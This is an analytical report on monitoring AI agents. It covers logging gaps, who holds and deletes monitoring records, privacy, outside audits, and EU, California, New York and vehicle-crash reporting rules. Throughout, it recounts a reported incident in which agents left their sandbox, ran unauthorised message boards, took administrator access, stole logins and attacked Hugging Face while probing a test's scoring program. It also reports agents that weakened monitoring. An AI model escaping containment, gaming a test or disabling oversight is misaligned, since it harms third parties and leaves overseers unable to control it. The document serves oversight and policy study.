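The simplest reason for gaps in the logs is the cost of storage. Security teams often pay for their central log store by volume, and according to Help Net Security's opinion piece, many have cut log sources to stay within budget. The person who cuts a source may not know that a detection rule in another system depends on it, so the rule stays switched on but never fires again. The piece cites the Picus report's finding that half of all detection rule failures come from gaps in log collection.

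Protecting customers' privacy is a better reason for operators to record less. Even with customers' names removed, the times and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify the person it worked for, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

Some gaps in monitoring also arise because checks delay an agent's work and adding a new monitor delays a product's release. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with the features vendors kept adding to AI tools that an organisation already used. A tool may have had adequate monitoring when the organisation bought it, but a later update might let it send emails that the monitoring doesn't cover.

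Operators also skip monitoring systems that they think are harmless. The METR and Redwood researchers found two unmonitored internal agent tools at OpenAI. Both were supposed to have read-only access to data, but the researchers believed this restriction could fail, though they had not confirmed it. It is reasonable to leave some activity unexamined. The shop, for example, has little need to keep every question about its opening hours. But the decision should depend on what an agent could do in that setting if its restrictions failed, as they did in July.

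### Finding the gaps

An operator can plant harmless faults to test its coverage as well as its monitor's recall. The shop might have an agent attempt a refund to a dummy account, then check whether the attempt reached the log, the monitor and a person. The last check matters because a later filter can discard an event that the monitor flagged correctly. If 100 such events in randomly chosen sessions all reach a person, the shop can be about 95% confident that it loses fewer than 3% of them. At a 3% loss rate, the chance of all 100 arriving would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind, along with tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch.

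OpenAI ran its new monitoring on the recorded activity from July, and Business Today reports that it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This replay tested whether the monitor would recognise the behaviour, but not whether the activity would have reached the monitor, because OpenAI supplied the records. A live case from September is better evidence of whether activity reaches the monitor. During a training run, a model reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But this is a single case that the monitor caught, so it can't show how many others the monitor missed.

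Planted events test only the systems where someone thought to plant them. To find forgotten systems, an operator can compare the list of systems that send telemetry with a separate record, such as its bills for model use. If the operator pays for 50 million tokens in a month and its traces account for only 40 million, some agent is running untraced. The audit should also confirm that the fields each detection rule needs are still arriving.

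Outside auditors have the advantage of not having built the system, but readers may learn little from their audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood exercise. The public has a short summary from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered sensitive, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found ways agents could have avoided the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't checked the fixes.

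Records held by other organisations can reveal activity that is missing from an operator's own logs. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The intruder was identified only when the two companies' records were compared.

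We can also use two imperfect sources to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the shop's monitor finds 40 wrong refunds in a month and customers complain about 20, with 10 on both lists. The monitor found half of the wrong refunds that customers reported. If it also found half of all wrong refunds, there were about 80. The two lists together contain 50, so both missed about 30. This works only if the two sources are independent. Customers rarely complain about a refund that is too large, and if the monitor also tends to miss those, the true total is higher than 80.

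A good result can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing coding work had twice weakened its monitoring systems. An annual audit could miss a lapse like that for months. An event planted every hour would expose it as soon as the expected alert failed to arrive, provided the agents can't change the program that checks for the alert.

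## Who holds the monitoring data

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face held different parts of the record of an intrusion, and neither company could explain the intrusion alone. Who holds a record affects who can use it to find a fault, and whether it still exists when somebody looks.

Custody is the power to possess, read and delete the records, and different parties can hold each part of it. Suppose the online shop stores its refund agent's traces with a cloud company and encrypts them with its own key. The cloud company possesses the files, but only the shop can read them. The shop can also delete them at any time, unless a contract, a law or a court order requires it to keep them.

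### Current retention terms

If the shop rents a model directly from OpenAI, both companies normally hold the text of the refund conversations. OpenAI's terms for its API, the interface through which businesses send requests to its models, provide for abuse monitoring logs, which can contain customers' prompts, the model's responses and the results of automatic checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The shop can delete its own traces at any time, but this doesn't delete OpenAI's copy.

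With OpenAI's approval, some businesses can get zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs. OpenAI may still keep some of their data, depending on which features they use. As of early November 2026, the API's agents feature didn't qualify, and OpenAI kept the data stored through it until someone deleted it. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If an agent calls a tool on another company's server, that company applies its own retention rules to whatever it receives.

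Anthropic now requires data retention by default for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six, all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos released since June 2026. Anthropic keeps these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, automatically checks them for harmful content during that time, and then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a law requires otherwise. The policy dates from 9 June 2026, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Customers who already had zero retention can still use it with older Claude models.

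In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said that the company would continue to offer zero retention for its frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. The two developers differ mainly in their defaults, because OpenAI's API terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing. It can then keep the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

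Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The website Hacker Neus quotes an Amazon notice warning that retained data will leave Amazon's security boundary. A bank that chose Amazon to keep its records with a single supplier would now have two suppliers holding them.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the whole record to itself. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July intrusion. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's attack logs from an attacker's commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so the logs and the stolen logins in them never left its systems. But there may be no second copy. If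 the organisation never switched on logging, or an intruder deletes the logs, the model's developer can't supply the missing records.

| | Direct customer of a developer | Customer through a cloud host | Organisation running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The customer, and by default the developer for about 30 days | The customer, the host under its own terms, and Anthropic for its covered models | The organisation |
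| Access | Each holder's authorised staff and monitors | Each holder's authorised staff and monitors | The organisation's staff and monitors |
| Power to delete | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy | The organisation |
| Duty to keep | Contracts, the developer's policy and the law | The same, plus the host's terms | The organisation's own policy and the law |

Storing text for 30 days is long enough to connect related sessions, but many faults last longer. OpenAI took 55 days to link its agents' first unauthorised internet access to the intrusion. If a customer's agent had a fault that took as long to recognise, the developer would already have deleted the first 25 days of text.

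### Detection without possession

Both developers have designed systems in which the customer keeps the records and the developer's software searches them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's system, which it planned with more than 100 businesses. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen logins. They send any alert directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the text.

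Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, welcomed the plan, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The bank keeps its logs while Anthropic runs the detection. Banks and law firms have a strong reason to want this, since rules often limit who may see their clients' information, and they already employ people with permission to read it. The customer pays its cloud provider for storage, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has made a temporary exception to its retention requirement that lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

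OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the developer slightly more information. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the text. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to restrict the customer, who may share the text to appeal. OpenAI previewed the system in August, and according to its API documentation, customers who use it with zero retention must now set up storage that they control.

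The difference between the two designs matters if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company whose logins have been stolen has every reason to investigate an alert. A company that is deliberately using the model for fraud would simply ignore it, so an alert that goes only to the customer can't stop the fraud. OpenAI's signal would at least tell the developer that something was wrong. (Anthropic still applies its real-time checks and its other enforcement systems to all traffic.)

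Neither arrangement makes it easy to search old records for a newly discovered kind of fault. Anthropic could search 141,006 old test runs in a day because it had the transcripts. If the records were in 100 customers' accounts, Anthropic would have to send each customer a new detector, and the search would be possible only where the customer had kept the records and allowed it.

### Privacy

A business chooses its retention terms, but the people whose words are logged usually have no say. The customer with the broken kettle has no agreement with the model's developer, though her message may contain her address and bank details. People who use a chatbot directly have more control. When someone deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If the user has agreed to let the company train on their chats, Anthropic may keep those chats in de-identified form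 for up to five years.

One way to protect privacy is to show analysts a summary of many conversations and keep the conversations themselves out of sight. Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in December 2024. It works in several steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
2. A program converts the descriptions into numbers and groups those with similar meanings.
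3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, since a group of two or three people might identify them.
5. A model arranges the remaining groups by topic, and analysts browse the result.

For the shop, an analyst might see that 340 conversations concerned damaged kettles and 60 concerned refunds arriving later than promised. The second group would reveal the agent's error about the refund period without anyone reading a customer's message. Unlike the daily counts that a central monitoring centre might collect, it would do so even if nobody had thought to count late refunds.

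But when Clio discards small groups, it also removes rare faults. Anthropic's three cybersecurity incidents involved only six test runs, so any minimum group size above six would have hidden them. The summaries are only as accurate as the model that writes them. Clio limits who reads the conversations, but a computer still has to process all of them. Clio seems best suited to finding common problems, while a separate monitor looks for rare and serious ones.

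A court order can also prevent a data holder from keeping its promise to delete records. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that the logs might contain evidence. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

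OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats generally ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The publishers could still seek evidence in the logs already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

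The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of their conversations to preserve. This is a good argument for not storing text that nobody needs. Moving the text into a customer's account would protect it less, since a court can order the customer to preserve or produce it. But a court can also help monitoring by stopping a company from deleting evidence of its own mistakes.

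### How the two companies joined their records

At least four organisations held parts of the record of the July intrusion. OpenAI had records of its agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, and the logs of its research systems. Hugging Face had logs from its own platform. The agents had used a computing environment at a third company as a base, and stored files in a user's account at a fourth, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

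Hugging Face filled one gap by recovering some of the agents' logs from the third company's environment while stopping the attack. According to its account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its investigators matched these logs with their own and reconstructed about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July. They couldn't identify the intruder from this record, and when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had carried it out.

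OpenAI, by contrast, could identify the agents but didn't know that they had broken into Hugging Face. On 20 July, while investigating its own alert, it found Hugging Face logins among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted the company about them.

OpenAI describes three matches between the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. The logins alone were suggestive, but several attackers can have the same stolen logins. The server's name pointed to OpenAI, and the shared account made a coincidence much less likely.

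Exchanging these details earlier might have saved up to four days. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July didn't include the server's name. If the investigators had already found the name and OpenAI had seen it in the disclosure, OpenAI could have searched its own systems that day. Publishing such details can warn an attacker or wrongly accuse a company whose server was hijacked, so a private exchange between security teams would probably be better. But a company has to know whom to ask, and Hugging Face had no public evidence that its attacker was an AI developer's test.

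The split also affected what each side concluded about the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. The actions alone did not show what the agents were trying to achieve, but they did show that the agents were being cautious. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever an agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result.

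### What the outside investigators could examine

The METR and Redwood Research investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence and their questions. According to their full report, OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues gave it as 7 to 13 July in a summary posted the next day. The difference hardly affected the work, because nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

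Within that week, they had enough evidence to establish how the agents communicated, divided their work and came to attack Hugging Face. To test whether OpenAI had given them a complete record, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outsiders can use this kind of check whenever they have two sets of records that should agree, even if the company controls both.

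Because of these limits, the investigators couldn't say whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. They also couldn't explain why OpenAI took so long to recognise what was happening. The May observation fell outside the period, and the June alert fell inside it but was part of a response they had agreed not to assess. OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the investigators' remit didn't include finding out how often.

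The end date also weakened the evidence from within the period. The investigators used a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held the board. An agent could have used that access to delete or edit old messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from after 13 July.

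The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search, and they substantially revised their report. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, but OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 of them, which the investigators used to check their estimates of the rest. They also couldn't question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down.

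Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that the model could have given them a misleading account without their noticing. Running some of the analysis on another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI might not have allowed some of the material in the transcripts to leave its premises.

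According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a fuller investigation should include looking for the causes in particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. METR expects this could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff spent at OpenAI. Investigators can still publish basic facts quickly after a short investigation, as long as readers don't mistake the findings for a verdict on the company.

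### The September pledges

Outside evaluators could start work before an incident occurs if they were based inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

The clearest result so far is OpenAI's agreement to let METR assess the monitoring of its largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI had also let researchers from METR and Redwood spend three weeks testing its internal monitoring. Before the pledge, Anthropic had announced that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of Anthropic's own incidents.

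These arrangements are better than reading a company's published summary, but they don't yet provide a permanent presence with guaranteed access. An embedded evaluator who can read only selected transcripts may know little more than a visitor. The pledge will be worth much more if evaluators can choose their own samples, prevent the deletion of records they need, publish findings the company dislikes, and keep their access after a critical report. Wijk and colleagues say they considered that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their wording. They stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator with a secure right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

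### The case for each holder

The argument for giving the records to the developer is that some misuse is visible only across several accounts, and the developer of a hosted model is often the only party that can monitor them all. The developer also knows the model best and can fix it or cut off a customer. If the developer reliably acts on what it finds, it should hold the records.

The last premise is the weakest. A developer that discovers a fault in its own model has a financial reason to call it minor, and OpenAI's decision to continue the test run in June shows that staff can also misjudge an alert in good faith. The other premises are stronger, but they support giving the developer access to the data, and it may not need to hold the data as well. Both new customer-storage systems rely on this distinction. They also reduce the harm from a break-in at the developer, which would otherwise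 have a copy of many customers' secrets.

The deploying organisation has a different claim to the monitoring data. It knows what the agent was supposed to do, owes duties to the people in the records, and usually has to store much of the same information anyway. If a bank already holds its clients' loan applications, leaving the agent's traces with the bank exposes their information to few additional people. A bank would also be reluctant to show its lending rules to a supplier that works for its competitors.

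However, many deploying organisations have no one who can interpret an agent's trace, and each organisation sees only its own part of a larger pattern. They have a conflict of interest too, since a shop that finds hundreds of wrong refunds may prefer not to tell its customers. The argument also fails for internal tests. When OpenAI tests an unreleased model, it is both the developer and the deploying organisation, so there is no customer to hold the records or receive an alert. Some of the longest documented delays happened in such tests.

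Independent evaluators should be able to read the records of serious incidents because they have no product to defend, can understand the transcripts, and can compare companies. That doesn't mean they should keep copies. The transcripts may contain working attack methods, stolen logins and trade secrets, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to protect them better than the developer can. METR's staff avoided this problem by working on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI still limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with over 100 in the private version. Protecting trade secrets may justify some limit, but fewer quotations give readers less evidence for checking the conclusions.

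A public authority can require companies to cooperate, while everyone else depends on a company's goodwill or on a contract. An authority could also combine the records of companies that don't trust one another, and it answers to the public. But few authorities have staff who can analyse thousands of agent transcripts, and a government archive of people's conversations with chatbots would seriously threaten privacy even if officials meant well. It would also be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. These objections are much weaker if the authority can only order a company to preserve particular records after an incident and let qualified people examine them.

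It is therefore probably best to divide responsibility for the data. The deploying organisation would hold the text, the developer's monitor would search it, and independent evaluators would read the records of serious incidents. A public authority would intervene if a company refused to preserve or show those records. This would cost more than leaving everything with one company, and it could leave some responsibilities with no one, as happened when neither Anthropic nor its testing partner realised that the models had internet access. For a developer's internal tests, guaranteed outside access to the records matters more than where they are stored, because without it the same company would run the agent, hold the evidence and decide what counts as an incident.

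### Aviation's pooled data

Airlines share safety records without giving every competitor access to them. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme in 2007. Airlines contribute data from routine flights and voluntary crew reports, which MITRE, a nonprofit, analyses in de-identified form. The participants agree to use the results for safety, not punishment, which makes crews and airlines more willing to report mistakes. An airline can compare its own rate of a problem, such as approaching a runway too fast, with the industry's rate.

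A similar pool could help AI operators find rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one session in 100,000 and each of 20 operators handles 200,000 sessions a month. Each operator would see about two cases a month, which it might dismiss as oddities, but the pool would contain about 40. Operators could also report how long each known fault went undetected. This would produce regular figures on detection delay, like those Mandiant publishes for computer intrusions. Nobody publishes such figures for AI systems.

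Some of what makes ASIAS work would be hard to copy for AI. Altitude and speed mean the same thing on every aircraft, whereas companies don't yet agree on what counts as an AI incident. Flight data is also easier to de-identify than conversations, which can contain anything. And so few companies develop the most capable models that removing a company's name might not hide its identity. A shared pool might therefore have to begin with counts and short descriptions in an agreed format, with the transcripts staying at each company.

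De-identified data also wouldn't have solved the July case, because it would have omitted the logins, the server's name and the account that connected the two investigations. Pooled data could have shown that agents at more than one company were reaching the internet when they shouldn't, but OpenAI and Hugging Face would still have needed to exchange the identifying details directly.

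## Legal duties to log, keep and report

European Union law will require certain AI systems to log their activity and the companies involved to keep those logs for at least six months. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but neither state requires developers to log what their models do. In all three places, the reporting deadline depends on when the company learned of the incident, so a fault can continue undetected for months without anyone breaking a reporting rule.

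### Logging and retention in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its logging duties to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products such as lifts. An agent that assesses people's loan applications for a bank would normally be high-risk, but the online shop's refund agent would not.

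The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a loan agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own agent is both the provider and the deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify whether the logs of an AI agent that handles loan applications must include prompts, the contents of tool calls or the chain of thought. A provider might argue that the names and times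 of tool calls are enough, although these wouldn't show that the agent had misread an applicant's income. Technical standards may settle what the logs must include.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is longer than any of the delays in the 2026 agent incidents with known dates, but if a fault lasted eight months, its earliest logs could be deleted before it ended.

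The words "under its control" leave a gap when a third company holds part of the record. Suppose the software company builds the loan agent on a rented model. The model's developer may hold the text of every model call, but it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan agent, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't require it to keep that text. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. That agreement could cover logs, but only if the parties include them.

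### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Once a high-risk system is on sale, Article 72 requires its provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. This is much closer than a logging rule to a duty to detect faults. But Article 72 sets no minimum share of faults that providers must detect and no time limit for detecting them, so it is unclear whether reading a small sample once a month would be enough. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

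Providers must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the reporting rule, requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter deadlines of 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for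 widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

It is unclear whether a deployer's knowledge can start the provider's 15 days to report. If the bank notices that its agent has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, but tells the software company two weeks later, the company might have one day left, counting from when the bank noticed, or the full fifteen, counting from when it was told. The Commission's draft guidance counts from the provider's own awareness, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. To limit such delays, the Act requires deployers to inform the provider immediately.

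Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, does set deadlines. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that their model was involved. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require logs of what a model does, but a company can hardly track incidents without them.

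### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) and incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and retention for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
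| Logging and retention for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The second row is misleading on its own. The Omnibus postponed the logging rules and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but not Articles 72 and 73. Formally, providers of high-risk systems must already monitor them and report serious incidents. But until the classification rules apply, it is hard to say which systems are high-risk, so these duties will probably have little effect before December 2027.

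The high-risk rules will generally not cover systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could start using a loan agent in November 2027, never redesign it, and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office stronger powers over most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain data the office needs to check compliance. A retention order could stop a company from deleting evidence on schedule, but the office first has to learn that there is something to investigate.

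### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

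The two laws use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
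- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

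Neither law expressly requires developers to log or monitor their models' activity. Both require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company promises in its framework to monitor every training run and doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York. A company that promises less monitoring has less to comply with. The only explicit retention rule is that developers who redact a published document must keep the full text for five years.

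SB 53 may help with faults that staff have noticed but managers haven't acted on. It prohibits developers from punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and send monthly updates to the person who raised one.

The definitions would still exclude most of the incidents of 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so only the fourth definition seems likely to apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they used deception to do it and whether this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator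 behind the law, called this a mistake.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely matches the July intrusion and may be too narrow, since a rule based on the last incident could miss a different kind of fault. But it would make monitoring a legal duty rather than a promise in a company's own framework.

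### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named manufacturers and operators until April 2028. They must report a crash only if the automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. Serious crashes must be reported within five calendar days of the company receiving notice, and less serious ones by the 15th of the following month. For a driverless car, a crash is serious if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed.

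Under the order, notice includes information from any source in any form, such as a customer's complaint or a news story, even if the company hasn't verified it. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist on 1 March and the car's software doesn't register the impact. The cyclist emails the company on 20 March. The report is due on 25 March, even if the company doubts the cyclist's story. The company can report what it knows and update the report later. A late report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

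The order works without a general duty to monitor because a crash usually leaves witnesses or damage, and somebody other than the company is likely to complain. But an AI agent that reads files it shouldn't may leave no trace outside its own logs. A broad definition of notice wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's incidents, because the affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed them.

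The order's precise definition of a crash can also leave out important faults. Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut wouldn't count, because a stopped car that hits nothing and contributes to no collision hasn't crashed. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't require a crash report either. NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to hear about them some other way.

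### When each clock starts

None of these rules starts its deadline when the fault begins.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| NHTSA's order | Notice, including an unverified allegation | 5 days |

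If a reportable fault begins on day 0 and the developer discovers it on day 90, a rule that allows 15 days from discovery lets the developer report it as late as day 105. The public authority may then learn of the fault three and a half months after it began.

Most of the wait comes from the delay in detecting the fault, which the reporting deadline doesn't affect. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would only bring the report forward from day 105 to day 93. If the company kept the 15-day deadline but found the fault on day 10, the report would arrive by day 25.

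Counting the reporting deadline from the event would be simple but unfair. The report would be due 15 days after the event, when the company might still have no way of knowing about the fault. Even a company with excellent monitoring would break the law whenever it found a fault after that deadline, which would give it a reason to hide old faults.

New York's reasonable-belief test is better than a pure discovery rule because a company can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. If an engineer reads logs on day 40 that clearly show the fault, the report is due on day 43, even if managers don't call it an incident until day 90. But the test doesn't require a company to check its logs, and a company that never opens them won't have the facts that trigger the deadline.

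The reporting deadline also depends on whose knowledge counts. A team at OpenAI noticed the internet access around 26 May. If that access had been reportable under New York's rule, the report could have been due around 29 May, long before the company's incident-response leaders knew about the agents' message board. A company could argue that it "learns" something only when the responsible people do, but that would give large companies more time than small ones simply because their teams don't talk to each other.

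### Do the rules reward not looking?

Reporting deadlines that start when a company finds a fault can put companies that monitor their systems at a disadvantage. For example, two companies could have the same fault on the same day. One reads its logs and finds the fault on day 2, so its report is due on day 17 and it has to explain itself to a regulator. The other doesn't look and never finds the fault, so it never has to report anything and appears to have a clean record.

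Some invented numbers show when this might affect a company's decision. Suppose a company has ten reportable faults a year. It would discover two without a monitor and nine with one. Each report costs it $50,000 in legal work and lost business, and the monitor costs $100,000 a year. The extra cost of looking is

7 × $50,000 + $100,000 = $450,000

a year. Monitoring pays for itself only if finding the faults earlier saves the company at least that much. It may well do so if the faults damage the company's own systems or anger its customers. If they mainly harm strangers, the company might save very little.

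Companies sometimes look for faults when they have no legal duty to, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs. But Anthropic searched just after a competitor's embarrassing disclosure, and it would be unwise to rely on every company to do the same when there has been no such disclosure.

How much a legal duty to monitor changes a company's incentives depends on enforcement. If the fine for failing to monitor were $1 million, California's current maximum for a violation, the expected fine would exceed $450,000 only when the chance of being caught was above 45%. A regulator that rarely inspects companies would need much larger fines to have the same effect.

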